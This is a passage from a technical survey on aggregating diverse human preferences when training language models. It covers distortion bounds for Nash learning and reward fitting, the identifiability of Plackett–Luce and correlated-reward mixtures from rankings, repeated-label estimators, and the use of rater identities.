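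0 ≤ 1.25 × (Nash policy's average) − 0.493 × (highest average),

and the highest average is at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

A fitted reward compares two responses only indirectly, through how each does against the other responses in the dataset. The proof therefore has to apply the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

| Method | Worst case with a free choice of policy | With β = 5 | When the policy must stay near the starting model |
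|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per rater | At least about β/2 | At least 2.53 | At least the same |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | 2.53 | The same |
| Reward fitting | Between about β and β²/4 | Between 3.48 and 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The approximations are for large β. The last column matters because training usually penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 5 and 97.5% of raters give the three responses a, b and c rewards of 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 2.5% give them 0, 1 and 0. Then b wins 3.1% of its comparisons against c, and a wins 3.0%. If c makes up 99.5% of the responses in the dataset, and a and b share the rest equally, the comparisons with c largely determine the fit, and b gets a higher fitted reward than a.

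Suppose also that the starting model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c, and that the limit on training allows the policy to move freely between a and b but not to c. Reward fitting then moves the policy to b, which has an average reward of 0.025, even though a has an average reward of 0.195. Nash learning moves the policy to a, which beats b 71% of the time.

This example depends on a dataset dominated by a response that the model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward fitting can be when the comparisons come from the starting model, as they commonly do. They show that the distortion of reward fitting has no limit if the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

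Nash learning also isn't better for every population, even though its worst case is better. In the earlier example of three summary lengths, it would train a policy that always writes the medium summary, which narrowly beats the other two but has the lowest average reward.

### Guarantees for every group at once

Nash learning's guarantee is for the whole population, so some groups could still do badly. The developer of a chatbot with user accounts often knows something about its users and could give different groups different answers. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning on each. But someone who is both a parent and a coffee expert belongs to two groups and can receive only one answer. The developer could run Nash learning on each combination of groups instead, but K overlapping groups can form up to 2^K combinations, most of them with few raters.

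*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that handles overlapping groups with one label per rater. It keeps a separate policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After every label, it updates all the groups that contain the rater. With enough labels, no single policy can beat the result by much on average in any group. If β is 5, the same inequality as before then guarantees each group at least 1/2.53 of the average reward of its own best fixed policy. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

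If group membership is unrelated to preferences, this factor can't be improved. It can be much better for groups whose members want similar things. Let S be the average reward that a group's members lose when they all get the group's best policy instead of their individual favorites. With β = 5 and enough labels, the method's average reward in that group is at most 1.53 × S lower than the best policy's. If all the members share a favorite and the policy is free to produce it, S is 0 and the method matches the best policy's average reward.

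Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings, then measured distortion in six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but left the worst-off group further from its best option than random choice did. In a second test, where a language model playing different people rated six texts, distortion was 1.07 with the new method and 1.36 with Nash learning, but random choice was much worse, at 1.74.

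In these main tests, simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher, a case for which the theory offers no guarantee. The advantage persisted in the coffee data when choices were noisy. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, so the size of the advantage may differ for groups chosen in advance.

### The argument for averaging

Shirali and colleagues defend the average reward as a target by arguing that the alternatives are not well defined. Even complete data on a rater type determine its rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between types. A rule for combining the types' rewards should therefore rank responses the same way whatever these constants are. Suppose the rule gives each response a score that depends only on that response's rewards. The difference between two scores must then be a function f of the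 differences in the types' rewards. This function satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and under mild conditions the only solutions are weighted sums, so the score must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant (an affine function).

The argument rules out the max-min rule, which picks the response whose least satisfied type has the highest reward:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Lowest reward | Average reward |
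|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Response b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response a, with 5 added for type 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Response b, with 5 added for type 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

Adding 5 to both of type 2's rewards changes none of its choices, but it changes the max-min winner from b to a. The average reward is higher for a in both cases.

A supporter of max-min can avoid this by choosing a reference response, such as a polite refusal, and measuring each type's gain over it, so that the constants cancel. The theorem doesn't cover such a rule, because a response's score also depends on the rewards for the reference. People may dispute the choice of reference, but it isn't arbitrary in the way the constants are. If all gains are positive, multiplying the types' gains, as in bargaining theory, gives a ranking that also doesn't depend on any type's unit of reward.

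The theorem does not apply to voting rules, for a similar reason. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda score gives the same order whatever the constants are, but that it depends on the dataset because it uses the rewards for other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Copeland's rule also needs only win rates. The maximin voting rule does too. It judges a response by its result against its toughest rival, and has nothing to do with the least satisfied rater. The theorem is therefore a good argument against applying max-min to raw fitted rewards, but not against voting or protecting the worst-off type.

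The theorem also doesn't determine how to weight the types. Shirali and colleagues see weighting every person equally as the natural choice, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Strong feelings and steady choices

The standard that rules out max-min is also a problem for the average if it applies to the unit of reward. A rater's choices determine only the reward difference divided by the temperature. Suppose half the raters prefer a by 1 and choose carefully, with a temperature of 0.5. The other half prefer b by 1.5 and choose less carefully, with a temperature of 1. An analyst who sets everyone's temperature to 1 will estimate that the first half prefer a by 2 and the second half prefer b by 1.5.

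| | True difference | Temperature | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +1 | 0.5 | +2 |
| Second half | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | | +0.25 |

The true average favors b, but the fitted average favors a. A rater with a large fitted difference may care a great deal or may have read both answers carefully. Asking the same rater again measures the fitted difference more precisely but doesn't show which explanation is correct. Averaging fitted rewards therefore gives more weight to consistent raters, unless all raters have the same temperature.

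If each type's reward unit could be chosen freely, a weighted sum of rewards would keep the same order under every choice of units only if it gave weight to a single type. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by fixing the link function and using the same temperature for everyone. Gölz and colleagues also use one β for all raters, as do Brodkey and colleagues. Their distortion bounds therefore measure the loss from not knowing who wants what, assuming that all raters have the same unit.

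Analysts could instead rescale each rater's rewards to run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, as research on voting often does. This removes the effect of temperature, but it also gives a rater who barely cares which response is chosen the same influence as one who cares a great deal.

### Comparing satisfaction between people

Economists argued about this problem long before reward models existed. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins held that observation can show that a person prefers one thing to another, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. He was willing to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction, but considered this an ethical assumption rather than a scientific finding. On this view, setting equal temperatures is a decision about how much each rater should count, and the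 developer should defend it as such.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known defense of adding up utilities. He assumed that each person's choices among gambles follow the standard axioms of rational choice, that society's choices do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society must then maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. Shirali and colleagues derive the same form differently, and their result does not determine the weights either. Amartya Sen later objected that utilities inferred from choices among gambles need not measure how well off people are, so maximizing their sum need not maximize total well-being. The same objection applies to rewards inferred from noisy clicks.

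Harsanyi thought that people can compare different people's satisfactions, and do so whenever they imagine having someone else's circumstances and tastes. He argued that if two people are alike in everything observable, there is no reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much they feel. Applied to raters, this supports assuming equal temperatures for people with similar backgrounds, instructions and working conditions. It gives less support for assuming them for a specialist who takes ten minutes on each pair and a hurried worker who takes twenty seconds, because their difference in consistency has an obvious cause other than strength of feeling. A developer would have to correct for that difference using evidence from outside the comparisons.

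Asking for scores instead of choices has the same problem. The coffee study used people's ratings as their rewards, so its distortion figures depend on the assumption that a 4 from one taster reflects as much satisfaction as a 4 from another.

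## Rankings of three or more responses

A rater can rank three or more responses instead of choosing between two. A ranking of a, b and c contains three pairwise choices, but it gives more information than three anonymous comparisons because it shows which preferences the same person holds. Developers lose this information if they split the rankings into pairs and pool the pairs.

For example, pairwise comparisons can't distinguish noiseless raters split evenly between the orders A, B, C and C, B, A from noiseless raters split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. A few rankings of all three responses would, because without noise the frequency of each order is the share of raters who hold it.

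### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings. If each response has a weight w = e^r, where r is its reward, then

P(a first, b second, c last) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b) / (w(b) + w(c)).

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) compares the Plackett-Luce model to drawing balls from a bag without putting them back. The chance of drawing a ball is its weight divided by the total weight of the balls still in the bag. If responses a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ranking a, b, c has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Response a ranks above b with probability 3/5, the same as in a direct comparison.

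For a single rater type, win rates therefore determine the probability of every ranking. This isn't true of a mixture of types. Suppose half the raters give a, b and c rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the other half give them −1, 0 and 1. Every win rate is 50%, as it would be if all raters were indifferent. But the orders a, b, c and c, b, a each make up 25.5% of the rankings, and the other four make up 12.2% each, whereas with indifferent raters all six would make up 16.7% each. Even the first choices differ, since b comes first in 24.5% of rankings instead of 33.3%.

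One ranking from each rater still can't show that raters stay in the same camp. Raters who all switched between the two sets of rewards from day to day would produce the same rankings.

### How many responses raters must rank

With K types and n options, rankings of all the options fail to identify some mixtures whenever n ≤ 2K − 1. For two types and three responses, the construction that Zhao and colleagues use gives pairs of populations like this one:

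| | Larger type | Smaller type |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 70% of raters, who put a first with probability 0.4 | 30%, who put a first with probability 0.8 |
| Another population | 80% of raters, who put a first with probability 0.6 | 20%, who put a first with probability 0.2 |

All four types are indifferent between b and c, so b ranks above c half the time, wherever a is placed. In both populations, a comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Each of the six possible orders therefore has the same probability in one population as in the other.

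The general proof also uses raters who are indifferent among all options but one. A type's distribution over rankings is then determined by a list of n probabilities, one for each place the remaining option can take. If n is smaller than 2K, any 2K such lists are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures with the same distribution over rankings, and the proof shows that each can have exactly K types.

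With two types and at least four responses, full rankings remove this ambiguity and identify the rewards and shares at every parameter value, up to relabeling the types. Pairwise win rates cannot identify the rewards and shares of some exceptional populations, however many responses there are. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that full rankings of 2K responses are also enough for K types when K is greater than two.

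The paper proves a weaker result for larger numbers of types. If n is at least 6, rankings generically identify up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! types, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial.

| Options ranked | Types that are generically identifiable | Exceptions are known to exist from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | Up to 2 | 4 types |
| 8 or 9 | Up to 6 | 5 types |
| 10 or 11 | Up to 24 | 6 types |

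The proof treats one ranking as several independent clues about a rater's type. With six options and two types, it works as follows.

1. Split the options into the pairs a and b, c and d, and e and f. Every ranking then answers three questions: is a above b, is c above d, and is e above f?
2. Within one type, the answers are independent, because no option appears in two pairs. If raters of that type put a above b with probability 0.9, c above d with probability 0.6 and e above f with probability 0.2, they do all three with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108.
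3. The eight possible combinations of answers form a 2 × 2 × 2 table, or tensor. Each type has a table of products like the one in step 2, and the population's table is their sum, weighted by the types' shares.
4. A two-dimensional table can usually be split into such products in many ways. A three-dimensional one generally has only one split, by a theorem that goes back to Joseph Kruskal. That split gives the types' shares and their answers.

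With more options, the proof uses two large groups and one pair. A group of three options has six possible orders, enough to separate six types, which is where the factorial comes from. The argument fails for some populations, so the result is only generic. For example, if both types in the six-option case are equally likely to prefer e to f, the third answer does not help distinguish them, and the table can be split in more than one way. The stronger result for two types shows that full rankings still identify them here, because full rankings contain more information than the three answers.

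These results cast doubt on a 2008 study that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. With four types, there are exceptions to identifiability when there are fewer than eight options, and the generic theorem requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. The theorems don't prove that such a set exists, but Zhao and colleagues want analysts to justify the uniqueness of the blocs before interpreting them.

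### Choosing the best of three

Shared features can reduce the number of responses each rater has to see. Chidambaram and colleagues, who proved that two-way choices can't identify an unrestricted distribution of tastes, also give a positive theorem for choices among three or more responses. They take it from the published version of the work by Bajari and colleagues. One choice from each of infinitely many raters is enough, and the raters need only pick the best response, without ranking the rest. The theorem assumes that

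- rewards are weighted sums of known features, with logistic noise;
- the features of each response vary freely over some region around zero;
- tastes are independent of the features of the responses that raters see;
- averages of high powers of the tastes don't grow too fast (Carleman's condition again).

The third response helps because it breaks the symmetry that makes opposite tastes cancel. Suppose one response has z more of some feature than the other two. A rater's taste for the feature is β, and E is the average over raters. Raters choose that response with probability

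1/3 + 2·E[β]·z/9 + E[β²]·z²/27 + …

With only two responses, the terms with even powers are zero. That is why, in an earlier example where 60% of raters had a taste for length of 2, two-way data couldn't show whether the other 40% were indifferent or evenly split between tastes of 3 and −3. But when raters choose among three responses, one of them a hundred words longer than the other two, they pick the longest 60.6% of the time if the 40% are indifferent and 65.9% if they are split. A few hundred choices would be enough to detect the difference.

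The second condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose a response's total length is always the length of its answer plus the length of its explanation. Then the weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ for answer length, explanation length and total length give every response the same reward as the weights β₁ + β₃, β₂ + β₃ and 0, so longer rankings don't help distinguish them. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) uses this substitution as a counterexample.

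In the simulation with opposite personalities, the third option helped only modestly with the opposite pair, and agreement with the remaining personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Each phrase scored −1, 0 or 1 on a single trait, so the features didn't vary freely and the theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open what happens when rewards aren't linear in the features.

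### Four responses, ranked three at a time

An example from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, appears to contradict the claim that three responses are enough:

| | Half the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture X | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Mixture Y | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

If raters rank only three of the four responses, X and Y produce identical data. In both mixtures, half the rankings of A, B and C are A, B, C and half are B, A, C, and the other sets of three match in the same way. Raters disagree about the order of A and B, and also about the order of C and D. In mixture X, those who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in Y they prefer D to C. No set of three responses includes both pairs, so only rankings of all four can reveal which preferences occur together.

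The example is consistent with the theorems because its raters make no errors and no known features link the four responses. Zhang and colleagues proved that logistic noise in choices among three responses is enough to make two types generically identifiable. Suppose one type in X gives A, B, C and D rewards of 6, 4, 1 and −1, and the other gives them 4, 6, −1 and 1. In Y, one type gives them 6, 4, −1 and 1, and the other gives them 4, 6, 1 and −1. When raters rank A, B and C with this noise, the order A, C, B appears in 2.1% of rankings under X and 0.3% under Y. It is more common under X because most raters who put A first there are of the type that also likes C.

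This information comes entirely from rankings that place C above a response every rater considers better. If A and B were each five units better still, the order A, C, B would appear in only 0.015% of rankings under X and 0.002% under Y. As this gap grows, the mixtures remain distinguishable in principle, but the number of rankings needed soon becomes impractical.

Shared features give an analyst another way to connect disagreements among raters. If A and B differ in length, and C and D differ in politeness, the analyst can ask raters to rank three other responses that differ in both. The analyst can then learn whether the raters who like length also like politeness, provided that tastes carry over from one set of responses to another. If the responses have no useful features in common and raters seldom make mistakes, a ranking has to include every disagreement that the analyst wants to connect.

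### Correlated rewards

Another way to describe which preferences go together is to let the rewards of different options be correlated across raters. In a well-known example from economics, half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer one company's red buses to another's. The blue bus is the first choice of half the passengers, because people who like one red bus also like the other. A Plackett–Luce model with one type predicts that each bus is the first choice of only a third of them, because all three pairwise win rates are 50%.

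*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the rewards of all options follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each option and a covariance for each pair. This is the general form of Thurstone's law, which Thurstone couldn't solve from pairwise choices. The paper proves that this is impossible with three or more options, because infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances fit any set of win rates that the model can produce, even after the analyst fixes the zero and the unit. A win rate depends only on the average difference between two rewards divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For example, if all the averages are equal, every win rate is 50% whatever the correlations are.

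Asking raters for the best of three removes the ambiguity. Combined with pairwise win rates, these choices give the probability of every order, because

P(a first, b second, c last) = P(b beats c) − P(b is the best of the three).

The proof that rankings of three determine the averages and covariances is geometric. Only differences between rewards affect the order, so a rater's rewards for three options can be represented as a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of options, divide the plane into six slices, one for each order. The plane is then stretched until the cloud of raters' points is round. The win rates determine each line's distance from the center of the cloud, and the share of raters in each slice determines the angles between the lines. Those angles were all 60 degrees before the stretch, so the new angles can be used to work out how much the plane was stretched,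 which gives the covariances. With more than three options, the pairs shared by overlapping triples are used to put all the estimates in the same unit.

The number of rankings required grows roughly as n²/ε², where n is the number of options and ε is the permitted error. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that no method can improve much on this rate. Their guarantee for a specific sample size is far less useful because it also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of the rarest order among any three options. Since γ can't exceed one sixth, this factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸.

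On public data about sushi, jokes and films, a model predicted better when trained on best-of-three choices than on pairs. On one version of the Netflix film data, for instance, its accuracy rose from 56% to 61%, but a simple model without correlations also reached 61%. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gain over the simple model to large differences in the options' average appeal, which the simple model also captures.

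The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For the best two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations chose fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The model with correlations chose sea urchin and tuna. Sea urchin is divisive, but people who like it tend not to like tuna, so more people found their favorite on the menu. A developer who offers users two versions of an answer faces a similar choice.

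### Making short rankings longer

Long rankings are scarce in preference data for language models, so Li and colleagues propose a way to extend short ones. They first tested how much length matters in a simulation with two, three or four types of rater. Each response was a list of numbers, one per type, and raters ranked responses by their own type's number. The researchers trained a small language model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning rankings to types and refitting each type's rewards, and then measured how often it assigned new rankings to the correct type. With pairs, accuracy for three or four types was near chance, even after training on 100,000 comparisons. Once the rankings contained more than twice as many responses as there were types, the model recovered the types.

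Longer rankings make this task easier because they reveal more about each new rater, and they may also help the model learn what each type wants. The test doesn't separate these two effects. Even someone who knew all three types exactly could assign only about 58% of pairwise choices to the right type if the three numbers were unrelated, because two or more types agree on many pairs. Chance is 33%, so the model evidently hadn't learned the types.

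But this result may reflect a weakness of the flexible model and its training more than a limit of the data. No two types had opposite tastes, so an analyst who knew that rewards were weighted sums of the numbers could, in principle, recover the types from enough varied pairs.

To lengthen the rankings, Li and colleagues have the original language model generate extra responses to each prompt. They place these, unordered, below all the responses that raters ranked. This adds the weights of the extra responses to the denominator at every stage of the Plackett–Luce formula.

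Adding responses that the raters never saw to their rankings can't provide new information about the raters. The method extends every ranking by the same rule, whatever the rater wants, so two mixtures that give the same probability to every original ranking also give the same probability to every extended one. The method does add the assumption that all types would put all the extra responses last.

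Li and colleagues offer a proof that extended rankings identify the types, but it doesn't cover the data the method produces. The proof assumes that any response, including the generated ones, can appear at the top, whereas the method always ranks the original responses first. With four original and four generated responses, the method produces only 24 of the 1,680 possible orders for the top four places. The proof also has a gap. In one case it assumes that some rows of a matrix are combinations of others, then concludes that all the rows are independent.

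If each response could have any reward, the assumption would have no effect on the best fit. The extra responses lose every time, so the fit would push their rewards toward minus infinity. Their weights in the formula would approach zero, leaving the original rankings with their original ambiguity. The extra responses can affect the result only because a neural network computes all the rewards from shared parameters. Training it to give generated text low scores may still improve its predictions, as other forms of regularization do.

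To justify placing the extra responses last, Li and colleagues scored them with ranking models trained on UltraFeedback, which ranks responses on four criteria. More than 81% of the extra responses scored below the existing ones, and none ranked in the top two. By this measure, up to 19% were in the wrong place, and the scores came from trained models instead of people. Errors could be worse for particular types of rater. If a minority of raters likes the plain style of the original language model, the method records the opposite of their preference on every prompt.

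In tests on real text from UltraFeedback, with the four criteria as types, the method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the correct criterion, compared with about 27% for mixtures fitted to pairs. It also predicted preferences better, though most of that improvement didn't depend on the extra responses. It predicted the order of two responses correctly 75.0% of the time with them and 70.7% without them, compared with 58% to 61% for the mixtures fitted to pairs.

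A second test used pairwise choices from 12 simulated personal profiles, and the method assigned 57.1% of the choices to the correct profile. The prompts or responses must have differed between profiles in ways that helped to identify them, because the choices alone can't explain this figure. A two-way choice has only two possible outcomes, so for any given pair a method can guess at most two of the 12 profiles. If the profiles were equally common and saw the same kinds of prompts and responses, no method could be right more than 2 times in 12, or 17%. To learn from the choices themselves how the profiles differ, a developer would have to ask the raters to rank the extra responses too.

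## Repeated labels, known raters and absolute ratings

Raters can keep comparing two responses at a time, rather than ranking more, while the developer collects more information about each comparison. The developer can ask the same rater again, record who gave each label, ask for a rating, or time the answer. Each method removes a different ambiguity and has its own drawbacks.

### What repeated labels reveal

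For a pair of responses, a and b, each rater has some probability p of choosing a, and p varies from rater to rater. If a rater labels the pair k times independently, the probability of choosing a every time is pᵏ. The share of raters who do so is therefore the population average of pᵏ, called the k-th moment of p.

With d labels from each rater, the analyst learns only the first d moments of the distribution of p across raters, where p is a rater's probability of choosing a. This is because a sequence with w choices of a has probability pʷ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʷ, a polynomial of degree d in p. The first moment is the win rate. The first two moments together give the variance of p across raters, which measures lasting disagreement.

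Suppose three quarters of raters choose a over b with probability 0.65, and the other quarter do so with probability 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for a is 0.62 higher than for b in the majority group and 2.94 lower in the minority group. The expected vote is even, but the average reward difference is 0.75 × 0.62 − 0.25 × 2.94 = −0.27, so b has the higher average reward.

Swapping the two responses changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.95. The vote is still even, but a now has the higher average reward. The second moment of the probabilities is 0.3175 in both populations, so a second label from every rater doesn't distinguish them. A third label does, because 20.6% of raters choose a three times in a row in the original population, compared with 24.65% after the swap.

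If the analyst knows that there are exactly two types, three labels per rater on a pair determine the two types' probabilities and their shares of the population. The moments in the original population are 0.5, 0.3175 and 0.206, and the two types' probabilities are the solutions of t² − 0.7t + 0.0325 = 0, which are 0.65 and 0.05. The win rate then gives the shares. In general, K types have 2K − 1 unknowns on one pair, which 2K − 1 labels per rater determine. If there could be any number of types, no fixed number of labels per rater determines the average reward.

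### How many repeats a ranking needs

To rank responses by average reward, we need to estimate the averages only precisely enough to get their order right. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many labels per rater this takes. They let rewards vary freely between 0 and 1 across raters and tasks, and assume Bradley–Terry choices with a known inverse temperature β. The earlier impossibility theorem relied on populations with a few arbitrarily strong preferences, which the limits on rewards exclude. Δ is the smallest gap between two average rewards.

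The obvious method estimates each rater's reward difference from that rater's labels, caps it at the largest possible difference, and averages over raters. This fails when many raters are at the limit. If such a rater chooses option a unusually often, the cap removes the excess, but nothing corrects an unusually low count. The average is therefore too low by an amount proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of labels per rater. Adding raters doesn't reduce this error, so the method needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² labels per rater, and halving the gap Δ quadruples this minimum.

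A different way of scoring the labels does much better. Write H(w) for the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w, with H(0) = 0. If a rater chooses a in w of d labels, the estimated reward difference is

(H(w) − H(d − w)) / β.

It works because the true difference is an infinite sum,

(1/β) × [ (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + … ],

and the average of the score is exactly the first d terms. The terms left out shrink exponentially as d grows.

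With three labels per rater, and rewards measured in units of noise so that β drops out, the population with the even vote gives these results:

| Times the rater chose a | Score | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 − 1.83 = −1.83 | 24.65% |
| 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 21.3% |
| 2 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 33.45% |
| 3 | 1.83 − 0 = 1.83 | 20.6% |

The average score is −0.0135, which has the right sign but is only a twentieth of the true difference, −0.27. About 36,000 raters are needed to distinguish the average from zero by two standard errors. With five labels per rater, the average is −0.056 and about 2,400 raters are enough, so the extra repeats reduce the total number of labels from roughly 109,000 to 12,000.

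Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of labels the harmonic method needs per rater is proportional to log(1/Δ). If β is 1, their error bound falls below an eighth of the gap after 18 labels for a gap of 0.01 and after 24 for a gap of 0.001.

No method can improve on this logarithmic growth. The proof constructs two populations with the same first d moments but opposite average reward differences, as the swap did above for two labels. Such populations exist because log(p/(1 − p)) isn't a polynomial, so even its best approximation by a polynomial of degree d has some error. That error is at least proportional to tanh(β/4)ᵈ/d, which falls exponentially as d increases, so d has to grow with log(1/Δ) to bring the error below the gap.

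For a fixed β, the two results depend on Δ in the same way, but they are much further apart when raters are very consistent. If β is 5 and the gap is 0.01, the lower bound requires at least nine labels per rater, while the harmonic method's error bound calls for about 640.

Most raters can stop much earlier if the number of labels is random. The method is called Russian roulette, after a technique for estimating infinite sums:

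1. Draw a number K for each rater, such that K is at least k with probability ρᵏ⁻¹/k. Here ρ is a constant below 1 but above the choice probability of the most decided rater. Collect K labels.
2. For each k up to K, record 1/k if the first k labels all favor a, −1/k if they all favor b, and 0 otherwise.
3. Divide each of these numbers by the probability that a rater reaches that k, add them up, and divide by β.

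The division makes up for the raters who stopped before reaching k. With K capped at the harmonic method's d, the two methods have the same average score. The average number of labels stays constant however small the gap is. With the ρ that Aiyer and Shao use in their simulations, this average is at most about 2.3 for β = 1 and 5.7 for β = 5. In simulations with β = 1 and gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

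A few raters still have to label the same pair many times. The theory treats these labels as independent, but people may remember their earlier ones. Existing data also fall far short of providing such repeats. The Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a repeat would have to be on the same prompt with the same two answers.

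### Correcting for disagreement with two linked labels

Shirali and colleagues propose an approximation that needs only two labels by the same person. It uses their earlier approximation, win rate ≈ σ(m) + σ″(m)·v/2 for an average reward difference m, and supplies the variance v that anonymous labels leave open. If J is the probability that the same rater chooses a in two independent judgments, then

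v ≈ (J − win rate²) / σ′(m)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function.

In the earlier example, half the raters prefer a by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the true average is 1. Ignoring disagreement gives an estimate of 0.80. With J equal to 0.513, solving the two formulas together gives 1.01.

Raters don't have to label the same pair twice. The researchers train a network on sets of two comparisons by the same person, which may concern different prompts, to predict the chance of both choices. They then give the network two copies of one comparison. If nobody in the data labeled a pair twice, the resulting prediction is an extrapolation that can't be checked against the data.

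In a small simulation with three rater types, ordinary direct preference optimization favored a compromise response, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward. The correction helped more when it was stronger than the derivation calls for, perhaps because the approximation leaves out higher moments.

The correction is also zero when the vote is evenly split, because σ″(0) = 0. In the population with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.05, the corrected estimate of the average difference is therefore 0, while the true value is −0.27. No other use of two labels could do better there, because the swapped population has the same first two moments.

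### One label from every rater type

A developer who knows each rater's type can recover the average without repeated labels. Suppose the types have equal shares, and one rater of each type labels every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a type's odds of choosing a over b are e^d, where d is that type's reward difference. The odds that all the raters choose a, against all of them choosing b, are the product of the types' odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the reward differences, so dividing it by the number of types gives the average.

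For example, we can treat the population with the even vote as four types of equal size, three choosing a with probability 0.65 and one with probability 0.05. All four choose a with probability 0.65³ × 0.05 = 0.0137 and all four choose b with probability 0.35³ × 0.95 = 0.0407. A quarter of ln(0.0137/0.0407) is −0.27, the true average difference.

Shirali and colleagues turn this into a training loss for direct preference optimization. The loss uses only the unanimous pairs and multiplies the model's implied reward difference by the number of types. With unlimited data, training on this loss leads to the policy that is best for the average reward.

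Most labels go unused, because 94.6% of the sets of four in the example contain a disagreement. Even so, about 225 sets, or 900 labels, are enough to establish the order by two standard errors, compared with 12,000 labels when each rater gives five and the types are unknown. Unanimity becomes rarer with more types. If ten types are all indifferent, only one set in 512 is unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can use the disagreements too if there are more than three types. Their theorem covers every loss that trains the policy directly, depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the new and old models give them, and finds the best policy with unlimited data. The average reward fixes only the product of the types' odds. A pattern such as "types 1 and 2 chose a, the others chose b" depends on the odds of types 1 and 2 alone, which can change while the product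 stays the same. If the loss gave weight to that pattern, the resulting policy would depend on something other than the average reward.

The theorem doesn't apply to indirect methods. For example, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each type, average the models' rewards, relabel the pairs by that average and train on the new labels. This uses every label but requires training and storing a model for each type.

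In the earlier test with three simulated types, unanimous labels helped policies trained by direct preference optimization about as much as they helped the reward model. The policies' agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. With human raters, a developer would pay for every round of labeling that ended in disagreement.

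### What rater identities add

Recording which rater gave each label takes little effort, needn't reveal who the person is, and lets an analyst learn which preferences occur together. Suppose half the raters want short answers about cooking, half want blunt answers about tax, and everyone chooses the style they prefer 80% of the time. If these are the same people, 34% of raters choose both the short and the blunt answer. If the two halves don't overlap, only 16% do. An analyst can tell these cases apart with two labels from each rater, one on each topic, but not with anonymous labels.

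Few raters label enough pairs to train their own reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining features shared across raters with weights specific to each rater. A neural network trained on everyone's labels computes the features of each response. A rater's reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight learned from that rater's own labels.

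They tested this on UltraFeedback with simulated raters, who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The network learned its features from about 61,000 labeled pairs. The researchers then kept those features fixed and fitted only the weights for 500 new raters. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices.

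Fitting personal weights to features learned without rater identities did no better than using a single reward for everyone. If some raters like adverbs and others dislike them, for example, their preferences can cancel in the pooled win rates, so a network can fit those rates without representing adverbs. Two large language models given the same ten comparisons in their prompts did no better than chance.

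A new rater still has to label comparisons that together vary every feature that matters to that person. Barreto and colleagues found that 30 comparisons worked well, but their simulated raters never made mistakes, so real people would probably need more. No number of labels can reveal a preference for something that the learned features don't capture.

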